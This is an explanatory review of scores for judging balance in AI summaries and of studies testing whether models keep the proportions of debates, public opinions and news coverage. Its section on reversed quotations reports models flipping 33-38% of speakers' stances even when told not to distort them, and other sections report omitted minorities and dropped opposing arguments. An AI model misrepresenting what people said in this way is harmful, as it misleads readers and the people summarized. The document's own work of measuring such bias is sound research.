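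The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual requests truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House's budget office issued guidance for agencies on the order in December 2025.

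For factual claims, the first principle amounts to weighting by evidence. It would support correcting the claim about injuries on the street, and it gives some support to flags, since it requires a model to acknowledge contradictory information. The second principle restricts what the developer adds. It seems to allow a faithful summary of a partisan leaflet, because the user asked for the summary and the partisan judgements come from the leaflet. Neither principle requires giving each side equal space.

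The order affects summaries most when an agency uses a model to condense public comments on a proposed rule. The agency could ask the model to give each view space in proportion to its share of the comments, to give every view equal space, or to list each distinct argument once, and it could defend any of these as neutral. The order leaves the agency, as the user, to decide how to divide the space.

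The government has nevertheless claimed some authority over which subjects count as ideological. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that wanted to keep its federal customers could decide it was safer for its model never to mention which groups were missing from a set of comments. A note that no women had commented would be accurate, and an agency might want it, but the company would have a commercial reason to leave it out.

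## Whether proportions can be measured

A council that asks a model for summaries that are proportional, or that give each side equal room, needs a way to check them. Counting by hand works for a hearing with 20 speakers but not for thousands of consultation responses, so researchers score summaries automatically. The most common scores measure whether a summary resembles another text or whether the source supports it. Newer ones measure how a summary divides its space, but each compares that division with a target that someone has to choose.

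### Word overlap and similar meaning

ROUGE is a long-established family of scores that count the runs of words a model's summary shares with another text. The other text is usually a reference summary written by a person, though it can also be the source itself. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. *BERTScore* (2019) explains that scores of this type are based on precision, the share of the summary's word runs that appear in the other text, and recall, the share of the other text's runs that appear in the summary.

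Suppose a speaker at the street-closure hearing says "the closure would slow the bus", which contains five pairs of adjacent words. The paraphrase "the bus would run late" shares only one of them, "the bus", so its recall is 0.2. The sentence "the closure would not slow the bus" shares four, for a recall of 0.8, although it means the opposite.

BERTScore was an attempt to fix the problem with paraphrases. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, so that "slow" and "delay" end up close together. *WRDScore* (2024) gives the formulas, where *p* is the set of words in the summary and *r* the set in the other text:

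precision = average, over the words in *p*, of the highest similarity to any word in *r*

recall = average, over the words in *r*, of the highest similarity to any word in *p*

The final score combines the two as the F1 score does in the evaluation of Consult. A word's best match can come from anywhere in the other text, so a word that John said can match one that the summary attributes to Paul.

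Cunningham and colleagues show the consequences in a toy debate about office spending. John wants more doughnuts, Paul objects, and Ringo prefers pastries. The last column of the table gives the researchers' remedy.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
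| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The paraphrase ranks last on both standard scores, below a summary that reverses two people's opinions and one that omits a third of the speakers. A developer who used either score to choose a model could end up with one that copies phrases from the source but leaves out speakers.

The remedy uses a second model, which reads only the summary and extracts the information about each speaker. BERTScore then compares each extract with that speaker's original words, and the results are averaged. Low recall for a speaker suggests omission, and low precision suggests misrepresentation. Three human experts checked the extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The paraphrase now scores higher than both faulty summaries, but only by about 0.05, and still far lower than the faithful one.

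The average over speakers can also hide a slant. Leaving all six opponents out of a summary of the hearing would lower the average about as much as leaving out six of the 14 supporters. Only comparing the two sides' averages would show that the summary had omitted one side entirely.

### Checks of factual consistency

Other scores test whether the source supports what the summary says. Many use an *entailment* model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. Early versions worked poorly because researchers trained the models on pairs of sentences but gave them whole documents to score. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) split the source and the summary into sentences, scored the pairs and combined the results. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

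In a question-answering check, a model writes questions based on the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers.

Either check could catch the reversal of John and Paul, since nothing in the debate supports the statement that Paul wants doughnuts. But both checks start from what the summary contains, so they would miss the omission of Ringo. They would also give a perfect score to a summary of the hearing that included only the supporters' three arguments.

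Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested how well such scores work on political text by building 370 summaries with known faults. Annotators marked the key points in sets of opinion articles from one political side. The researchers then assembled summaries that left out some key points and added false ones, either taken from the other side or made by reversing a real point. One summary praised Ron DeSantis's proposal for an election police squad, which the original article had attacked.

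They measured coverage in key points, and defined *faithfulness* as the share of the summary's points that are genuine. A summary with four of the hearing's five opposing arguments and one invented argument would score 0.8 on both. The table shows how closely several automatic scores ranked the summaries in the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| Automatic score | Match with coverage | Match with faithfulness |
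|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (recall) | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| BERTScore (recall) | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| SummaC | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| AlignScore, a later consistency check | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Language model asked to rate coverage | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Language model asked to rate faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.71 |

SummaC's near-zero results suggest that a score that works on one kind of text may not work on another. The small language model, with seven billion parameters, did best overall but picked the more faithful of two summaries only 54% of the time. A developer therefore needs at least two scores, one for what is missing and one for what is wrong.

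The coverage and faithfulness scores in this test don't measure how much space a summary gives each side of a debate, because each summary presents only one side. A summary of both sides could include every argument and still give one side a paragraph and the other a clause.

### Distance from a target

Proportions were easy to measure when summaries consisted of whole tweets selected by an algorithm, as in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, because researchers could count the tweets. In the paper's collection of tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, women wrote 62% and men 38%, so a proportional selection of 50 tweets would contain 31 by women. The split mattered because women reported serious side effects such as heart palpitations and men did not.

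*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) distinguishes two targets for such selections: *equal representation*, which corresponds to equal room, and *proportional representation*, which corresponds to proportional faithfulness.

Balepur and colleagues measure the distance from both targets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of shares. If a summary gives side *i* the share *sᵢ* and the target share is *tᵢ*, then:

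distance = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *tᵢ*)

The distance is zero only if the shares match exactly. If a source splits 70/30, as the hearing's speakers did, an even summary's distance from the source is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. A 70/30 summary's distance from an even split is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082.

| Summary's split | Distance from an even split | Distance from the source |
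|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.087 |
| 60/40 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| 70/30 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 87.5/12.5 | 0.316 | 0.086 |

No summary of this source can score zero on both measures. The 60/40 summary comes fairly close on each but follows neither rule. Balepur and colleagues note that summaries can improve on both measures with their data because the document collections are already fairly balanced, averaging 65/35 and 62/38. For a source that splits 95/5, an even summary would score about 0.83 against the source, so the choice of target would matter far more.

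The names of these scores can mislead. Balepur and colleagues call closeness to an even split "fairness" and closeness to the source "faithfulness", while Zhang and colleagues call closeness to the source "ratio fairness". Two developers could therefore both report that their summaries are fair but be measuring different things.

A distance also does not show the direction of an error. The last row of the table describes a summary that gives the majority seven eighths of the space, and its distance from the source is almost the same as the even summary's. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (2026) has formulas that separate the two errors. If *q* is the majority's share of the source, a summary that flattens the split gives it

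½ + *c*(*q* − ½), with *c* between 0 and 1,

and a summary that exaggerates the split raises the majority's odds, *q*/(1 − *q*), to a power *a* greater than 1. For the hearing, *c* = 0 gives an even split, and *a* = 2.3 gives about 87.5/12.5. Someone who estimated *c* or *a* from many summaries could tell whether a model tends to shrink minorities or enlarge them.

All these formulas depend on how much of the summary goes to each side, which is hard to establish once a model has reworded everything. Balepur and colleagues have models cite a document after each sentence, and they count the cited documents on each side. This count is easy to check, but it includes a document only once, whether it gets a word or a paragraph in the summary. Each document also has a single label for its side, so a sentence that draws an opposing point from a mostly supportive article counts as support.

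Zhang and colleagues estimate the split from the summary's wording. In one version, they compare the summary with all the text from each group and convert the similarity scores into shares. The conversion depends on a setting called temperature. If a summary's similarity is 0.60 to the supporters' text and 0.55 to the opponents', the shares are 51/49 at a temperature of 1, 62/38 at 0.1, and 73/27 at 0.05. They chose 0.1 because it agreed better with human judgements. That is a sensible way to choose, but the percentages are much less reliable than a count of speakers.

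They also allow some tolerance, counting a side as underrepresented only if its share of the summary falls below 80% of its share of the source. The hearing's supporters would need at least 56% of the summary and its opponents at least 24%, so a 60/40 summary passes and an even one fails. The choice of unit can reverse such results. The hearing's two sides used equal numbers of words, so by word count the even summary has a distance of zero.

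Another approach is to decide the balance before the model writes anything. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, reduce each film review to a positive or negative verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing. An algorithm picks the set of verdicts with the least total disagreement with the reviews, and a language model only puts that set into words. Anyone can inspect the verdicts separately from the prose. But if the algorithm simply adds up the disagreements, it will choose the majority's verdict on each aspect. For the hearing, the summary would report support for the closure and omit the 14 to 6 split, unless the system also gave the model the counts.

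### Repeated arguments

Proportional representation works poorly when one side repeats itself, as in a set of reviews that Li and colleagues invented. Of the 18 positive reviews, ten praise feature A, six praise B and two praise C. Of the nine negative reviews, two each criticize D, E, F and G, and one criticizes H. A summary that matches the two-to-one split praises A and B twice each and criticizes only D and E. A better summary praises A and B once each and criticizes D, E, F and G.

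Their alternative, *equal coverage*, asks how well the summary reflects the documents on each side. After splitting the summary into simple statements, they use an entailment model to estimate the probability that each document supports each statement. A group's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all pairs of its documents and the summary's statements. The score is then

EC = average, over the groups, of |overall coverage − group's coverage|

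and a lower score means a fairer summary. If a review supports a statement with probability 1 when both are about the same feature, and 0 otherwise, the two summaries compare as follows:

| | Repetitive summary | Better summary |
|---|---|---|
| Positive share of statements | 67% | 33% |
| Coverage of positive reviews | 0.296 | 0.148 |
| Coverage of negative reviews | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| EC | 0.111 | 0 |

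The hearing has the same problem. A summary that included all five of the opponents' arguments and kept a 70/30 split of statements would need about 12 statements from the supporters. They have only three arguments, so the summary would have to state each one about four times.

The equal coverage result depends on who made which argument. Suppose each speaker made only one. The supporters were divided among their three arguments, two opponents talked about deliveries, and one opponent made each of the other four points. A summary that lists all eight arguments once then has an EC of zero, because every speaker supports exactly one of the eight statements. Each person at the hearing is represented equally well, even though the smaller side gets five eighths of the list.

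Suppose instead that all 14 supporters made all three of their side's arguments. Each supporter then supports three of the eight statements, while each opponent supports one, and the EC rises to 0.125. Dropping two of the supporters' arguments and keeping all five of the opponents' would bring the EC back to zero, but the summary would then be a poor account of the hearing. Equal coverage removes the need to repeat an argument, but when people on one side agree with each other, it can treat that side as having too much coverage.

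Li and colleagues tested their equal coverage score on 25 sets of Amazon reviews where it and proportional representation disagreed about the summary. Human ratings agreed with equal coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in 8. However, the raters first had to identify all the *unique* opinions in the reviews, which encouraged them to ignore repetition. The result shows that the score captures this idea of fairness, but it is weaker evidence that people prefer that idea. Li and colleagues also could not check the entailment model's accuracy on reviews or tweets, because they knew of no suitable test data.

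Their formula also doesn't measure whether a word such as "most" is accurate, so a separate check would have to compare "most speakers" with the actual count.

A second score, *coverage parity*, measures consistent lean across many summaries. It averages how far the coverage of each side's documents is above or below the overall coverage, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If half of a model's summaries favoured supporters and the other half favoured opponents, the model could score zero even if every summary was badly skewed. The council would also need the score for single summaries.

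### Argument graphs

Counting documents or statements doesn't capture how arguments relate to one another. If an opponent says that shops will lose customers and a supporter replies that sales rose in another city, the reply helps the case for the closure by weakening an objection. Cunningham and colleagues represent such relations in parliamentary debate as a graph. The provisions under debate are its fixed points, and each argument from a speech supports or attacks a provision or another argument.

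The *pro-con ratio* of a provision is the number of arguments in its favour divided by the total number of arguments for and against it. A rebuttal of an argument against the provision counts as an argument in favour. If each distinct argument counts once, the ratio is 3/8 (0.375) in the hearing, 3/6 (0.5) in the proportional summary given at the start, and 3/7 (about 0.43) in the equal-room summary. The equal-room summary is therefore closer to the hearing by this measure.

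The method also gives each provision a *strength* between 0 and 1. In the tests, provisions start at 0.5 and arguments from speeches at 0.2. The combined force of several arguments with strengths *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on is

1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

so each further argument adds less than the one before. If *S* is the combined force of the arguments that support a provision directly and *A* that of the arguments that attack it, the provision's strength is

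0.5 + 0.5(*S* − *A*)

For the hearing, three supporting arguments give *S* = 0.488 and five opposing ones give *A* = 0.672. The closure's strength is therefore about 0.41, which means net opposition, although 14 of the 20 speakers supported it. If each speaker's statement enters the graph separately, with 14 in favour and 6 against, the strength is 0.61, so the result still depends on whether the unit is an argument or a speaker's statement.

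To compare a summary with a debate, they build a graph for each. *Balance consistency* is the share of provisions whose strength stays on the same side of 0.5. A stricter measure is the share whose strength changes by no more than 0.1. They applied both to summaries of two European Parliament debates by two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku:

| | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
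|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance consistency | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Strength within 0.1 | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

These figures are low, and they stayed low when the researchers changed the starting weight of the arguments. The most striking case comes from a debate about the internal market and globalization, where one provision called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. The provision's strength was 0.47 in the debate, a slight lean against. It was 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which suggests near-consensus in favour. Haiku's summary kept three supporting arguments and only one attack, while Sonnet's kept five supporting arguments and six attacks.

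The example also shows how loose the links in the graphs can be. Of the three sentences that count as support in Haiku's summary, one says that Europe must invest in education, research and innovation, and another says that isolation is not an option. Neither mentions the Better Regulation programme, and a careful reader might decide that they are unrelated to it.

A language model made those links. Cunningham and colleagues first had experts in EU politics label 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. The experts agreed on 76.6% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 74% of the final labels and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 68%. The researchers built the graphs with Haiku to save money, so roughly a third of the links could be wrong.

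The strength formula creates another difficulty, because a summary can keep a debate's proportions exactly and still fail. In a debate with 40 arguments for a provision and 20 against, *S* and *A* are both close to 1 and the provision's strength is about 0.51. A summary with four arguments for and two against has the same ratio, but its strength is about 0.62, so it fails the test of staying within 0.1. The formula tends to put long debates closer to 0.5 than short summaries of them. A provision that nobody discussed also has a strength of 0.5. Of the seven provisions for which the researchers list strengths, four had a strength of 0.50 in the debate, and for these even a slight lean in a summary would count as a failure.

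The debate and summary graphs also follow different rules. In a debate, an argument can respond only to earlier ones, while the sentences of a summary can support each other in a loop. Three supporting arguments and one attack at their starting weights would give a strength of 0.64, so the rest of the rise to 0.89 must come from links among the summary's own sentences.

Haiku's summary did cut most of the opposing arguments, as a reader can confirm from the arguments it kept. The graph is useful for finding such cases and showing which arguments disappeared. With only two debates and this much uncertainty about the links, the percentages are too unreliable for estimating how often models distort a debate.

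### The position behind each score

A developer who picks one of these scores also picks a view of what a good summary is:

| Score | Summary that scores best | Position it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | Says only what the source supports, whatever it leaves out | Any, since it does not measure balance |
| Similarity speaker by speaker | Represents every speaker accurately | Keeping proportions, loosely, by speakers |
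| Distance from an even split | Gives each side the same share | Equal room |
| Distance from the source's split | Gives each side its share of the source | Keeping proportions, in the chosen unit |
| Equal coverage | Reflects each side's documents equally well | Fair coverage of what each side said, without matching its share of space |
| Pro-con ratio | Keeps the ratio of arguments for and against | Keeping proportions, by arguments |
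| Balance consistency | Keeps the same side ahead on each provision | A weak form of keeping proportions |

Balance consistency is a weak test because a summary can leave out the side with fewer arguments entirely and still pass. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' toy examples, a quarter of the arguments in a debate about a proposal are in favour, yet a summary with no arguments in favour has perfect balance consistency.

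None of the scores measures due weight, which depends on evidence outside the source. They can also penalize correct flags. The note that the city's injury counts contradict one opponent is correct, but a factual consistency check would mark it as an error because nothing in the hearing's transcript supports it. A council that wanted proportional summaries with flags would have to score the two separately, checking the summary against the transcript and each flag against the record it cites.

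## Whether models keep the proportions of what they summarize

Researchers have tested how models summarize debates, public opinions and news. In most experiments, the summaries covered some speakers or views less fully than others, but the cause varied with the task. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how the newest ones perform.

### Speaking order in the European Parliament

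The most detailed evidence on transcripts comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The debates contain 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. They chose old debates because they wanted to compare summaries of the speeches in their original languages with summaries of the English versions, and the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two smaller open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3.

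They used Alibaba's Qwen3 to reconstruct each speech from the summary, then scored the summaries speaker by speaker with BERTScore, as in the doughnut example. A speaker the summary ignored scored zero because there was nothing to reconstruct. The choice of reconstruction model made little difference. When the researchers repeated the reconstruction with four models on 147 speeches, the scores from every pair of models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

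The summaries represented some speakers better than others because of when they spoke. The Claude models favoured early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last ones and ignored many in the middle altogether. The researchers described the pattern with a regression, where *x* is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*²

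For summaries written in a single step, their coefficients imply these scores:

| Model | Start of the debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The paper is inconsistent about GPT-5. When discussing a plot of the scores, the researchers say that GPT-5 does not show the order effect, but their regression gives it a statistically significant β₁ of −0.841, and they conclude that all five models show the effect. They may have missed GPT-5's decline on the plot because it is small. Its implied score falls by only about a fifth from the start of a debate to the end, without a dip in the middle.

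An order effect can bias a summary when one side speaks before the other, even though the effect itself favors no political position. If the city had called all the supporters of the street closure before the opponents, a model with Claude Sonnet 4's pattern would have represented the supporters better on average, regardless of what either side said.

### Equal attention and speech-by-speech summaries

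The simplest remedy is to ask the model for balance. Cunningham and colleagues added an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers", but it did not significantly change any model's order bias. With GPT-5 it seems to have lowered the scores of all speakers, since the coefficients imply that the score of a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Perhaps GPT-5 gave each speaker a line too short to convey much, but the researchers did not examine this.

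Breaking the task into steps worked better. The model first summarized each speech on a fixed form, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. In a one-level version, it then combined the forms into a summary of the debate. In a two-level version, it wrote separate summaries of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across all the speeches, then merged the four.

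The two-level version reduced the order effect in all five models. For a speaker in the middle of a debate, the implied score rose from 0.17 to 0.26 with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.08 to 0.15 with Phi-4. GPT-5's scores became nearly flat, at 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41 for the start, middle and end. Part of the improvement was redistribution, however, because the score for opening speakers fell from 0.46 to 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 4. A council that wants every speaker treated alike would accept this lower score, but one that wants the fullest possible account of the opening statements might not.

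In earlier research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, dividing up a source improved summaries of scientific papers but harmed summaries of every other kind of text tested. They attribute their better result to the form, which breaks each speech into parts that a model can easily compare with those of other speeches.

### Language and party

Speakers of less common languages also fared worse. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the Parliament's languages by number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had seen in training. Scores were lower for languages with fewer articles, though this effect was smaller than that of speaking order. Summarizing each speech first brought little improvement.

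The researchers had expected the gap to disappear when the models worked from the official English translations, but it remained. One possible reason they give is that the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language, which could lose information. The measurement may also be at fault, because the scoring program compared an English reconstruction with a speech in, say, Estonian, and such programs work less well in languages with little training text. An accurate summary of the Estonian speech could therefore have received a low score.

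When Phi-4 wrote its summaries in one step, it left out so many speakers that no difference between parties was visible. When it summarized each speech first, its summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others. The Claude models' summaries tended to do the same.

To find out whether this was inclusion bias or misrepresentation, the researchers looked at recall and precision separately. Left-of-centre parties did better mainly on recall, so the summaries included more of what their members had said. The evidence on misrepresentation is less clear because the researchers gave omitted speakers a perfect precision score, reasoning that the summary had attributed nothing false to them. A party whose members were often omitted could therefore appear to be represented very accurately.

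The comparison between parties accounted for speaking order, but not for the length or style of the speeches. If left-of-centre members made their points in a way that was easier to condense, their speeches would score higher without any political preference in the model.

### A thousand opinions on one question

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarize many short answers, which is what public consultations usually produce. It used ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, each answered by 300 people in the United States. Another 4,500 people rated some of the summaries. The researchers used those ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given person's opinion. Its scores had only a moderate correlation with people's ratings, about 0.48, but the best general-purpose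 language model they tried as a judge reached about 0.20.

The researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries represented those who answered yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

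The researchers also used a program to find answers with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models also represented these answers less well, with an average gap of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

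The gaps do not prove that the summaries distorted the proportions of the source, because a proportional summary would also give very little space to an opinion that one person in a thousand holds. One participant used AI for help with fermenting kombucha, and a short summary could reasonably leave that out. The score measures how well each person's opinion comes through, so it tests equal coverage better than it tests proportional faithfulness. To test proportional faithfulness, the researchers would have had to compare a minority's share of the summary with its share of the answers.

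Some people who saw themselves as a minority also gave ordinary answers, such as that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. The researchers suspect that models leave these out because the answers are tentative. If so, the summaries would favour confident people, which would be a problem for a consultation even if no political side lost out.

### News from the left, centre and right

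For *When Bigger Isn't Better*, researchers collected 742 articles about 181 news events. Outlets on the left, in the centre and on the right had all covered each event, according to ratings by the website AllSides. Thirteen open models from three families summarized the articles. In one test, the researchers supplied equal numbers of articles from each leaning, so a proportional summary would have drawn a third of its content from each. A program that classifies political text found a different split. These are four of the 13 models:

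| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 27% | 22% | 51% |

Every model gave the centre between 4% and 22%, and the balance between left and right varied by model family and size. Medium-sized models were often the fairest, and fairness did not consistently increase with size.

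The low figures for the centre may partly reflect the classifier. Outlets that AllSides places in the centre often publish plain reports, which contain few recognizably centrist sentences. If the classifier tends to label sentences from these reports as left or right, the centre would get a low share even in a proportional summary. The differences between models are therefore more informative than how far any one model's share is from one third.

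The researchers tried four prompts meant to make the summaries fairer. Step-by-step guidelines gave the most consistent results. Detailed information about each publisher's leaning was less useful and made the summaries worse in some respects. The prompts made the tone fairer, but summaries from all three model families also mentioned fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles. Having the largest model in each family pick the fairest of several summaries helped Llama give more equal room, made Gemma worse on most measures and left Qwen about the same. None of these methods did much to preserve how favourably the articles had portrayed the main people and organizations.

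An earlier study tested whether a summary that is supposed to be neutral resembles one written for a party. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, gathered 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models wrote three summaries of each article: a default one, one aligned with Democratic views and one aligned with Republican views. The researchers trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the Democratic ones and another to tell them from the Republican ones. A classifier that often gets the answer wrong indicates that the two kinds of summary are similar. Their index is

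P = accuracy for default and Democratic − accuracy for default and Republican

If the classifiers were right 60% and 69% of the time, P would be −9 percentage points, which would mean the default summaries were closer to the Democratic ones. The largest differences the researchers found were −9.49 on guns and −6.14 on healthcare.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Google's PaLM 2. The index also does not check the summaries against the articles, which is the comparison that matters most for faithfulness. If the articles were closer to Democratic positions, faithful summaries would be too.

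### Summaries in web browsers

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, compared 41,331 summaries with the 13,777 articles they were based on. The articles came from 15 American news outlets, and the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet wrote the summaries. On average, the article supported 83% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining sentences contained something that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Accuracy was about the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

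The summaries often toned down an article's political stance, but not equally for the two parties:

| Article's stance | Number of articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

Xia and colleagues treat a more neutral summary as an improvement, but it is less faithful for a reader who wants to know what the article argues, as the neutral summaries in the Fane experiment showed. The uneven rates also change the overall picture for someone who reads only summaries. Articles hostile to Republicans outnumbered favourable ones by about 5 to 1, but among the summaries that kept their article's stance, the ratio was about 6.6 to 1.

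Some of this may come from the articles rather than the browsers. Xia and colleagues read a selection of the articles and suggest that they expressed the two stances differently. For instance, if reporters mostly conveyed hostility through facts and approval through adjectives, any short summary would lose more of the approval.

On a separate measure of ideological slant, Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. The wording of the articles can't fully explain this gap, because Chrome and Comet summarized the same articles and treated the two sides almost alike. Chrome toned down 28% of right-leaning articles and 30% of left-leaning ones, and Comet 19% and 21%.

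### Reversed quotations

A summary can include the right number of speakers from each side and still get the balance wrong by changing what they said. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, gave seven models ten interview statements on a political topic and asked for a news article. The experiment covered 31 topics, with left-right splits from 1:9 to 9:1. The prompt let the models take a side but required them to quote accurately and not distort what people meant.

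In the resulting 10,850 articles, 33% to 38% of the quotations, depending on the model, reversed the speaker's stance. At a rate of 35%, a summary that quoted everyone at the street-closure hearing would present about five of the 14 supporters as opponents and about two of the six opponents as supporters, showing a split of 11 to 9.

Ordinary summaries probably contain far fewer reversals. The prompt invited the models to take a position, which encouraged distortion of the quotations in a way that a request for a summary does not. All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the quotations. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people, but that check covered only 150 articles by one model about immigration. The experiment does show that prohibiting distortion in the prompt was not enough to prevent it.

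Yoo and Shin's results also support the view that political tests are a poor guide to how a model handles other people's words. When asked to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement, GPT-4o chose the left-wing one 98% of the time, yet 47% of the articles it wrote leaned right. Even when the source material included five statements from each side, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average.

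### Position, length and political lean

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the order of the material matters. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2025) found that it did. They used 907 political issues from The Flip Side, a publication that collects commentary from the American left and right. For each issue, 11 models received about ten passages, half from each side, and wrote a one-sentence summary of each side's view. The researchers then measured how much of each passage's wording reappeared in the summaries.

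The stronger models mostly drew on the correct side's passages, but every model took the most from the first passage it received. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favoured early passages the least, though still more than people did in their own summaries. By contrast, *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports no significant effect from putting articles from the left, centre or right first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also reports no meaningful effect of order in its study of public opinions.

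The studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. A summary can omit an article from the middle of a set, or one short opinion among hundreds, without much effect on the political balance if another source makes the same point. In a parliamentary debate, each speaker counts separately, so leaving one out matters even if a colleague said the same thing. The order of the sources is therefore a greater risk when summarizing a hearing, where people expect to find their own contribution, than when summarizing overlapping news reports.

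Length had a smaller effect. In the experiment by Deas and McKeown, models took somewhat more distinctive wording from longer passages. If that holds for transcripts, it would help the opponents at the hearing, who spoke for longer on average. The models also took less from passages with very many or very few emotionally charged words, and summaries written by people showed the same pattern more weakly. An angry resident might therefore get less room in the summary than a mildly annoyed one with the same complaint. Both findings come from models released in 2024 or earlier and may not apply to current ones.

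Political lean is the hardest cause to establish, because the automatic scores may also be politically biased. Deas and McKeown saw no noticeable errors in a pair of summaries about testimony by William Barr, then US attorney general. But a standard check of factual consistency gave the summary of the left's view 0.8 out of 100 and the summary of the right's view 94.4.

In one study, BERTScore was higher for summaries of the left's view for most of the models tested, while two consistency checks were higher for summaries of the right's. The finding that left-of-centre parties did better in summaries of European Parliament debates is based on BERTScore, so it may depend on the choice of metric. The two studies used different versions of the score and different kinds of text, so the party effect may still be real. It would be more convincing if people had read a sample of the summaries and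 found the same gap.

### One model for each document

Balepur and colleagues tried to prevent omissions with MoDS, a system that organizes several instances of the same model like a panel discussion. Each "speaker" has access to one document, and a "moderator" decides which speakers to call on.

If each resident's statement at the hearing were a document, the system would first choose a few topics, such as safety and local business. For each topic, the moderator would pick the relevant speakers and write a separate question for each. It might ask the shopkeeper's speaker about lost customers and the courier's about loading times. Each speaker would find the most relevant passages in its own document and list the points for and against the closure. The system would put these points in an outline, recording the source of each, and a model would write the summary from the outline.

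The table compares MoDS with a single prompt that contains every document, and with a simpler method that summarizes each document and then merges the summaries. The results are for the document collections from Debatepedia, with three topics per summary. Distances are as defined earlier, with zero a perfect match.

| Measure | Single prompt | Summarize, then merge | MoDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents cited in the whole summary | 59% | 79% | 87% |
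| Documents cited in the average paragraph | 28% | 36% | 61% |
| Distance from an even split, whole summary | 0.209 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Distance from an even split, paragraphs | 0.434 | 0.298 | 0.126 |
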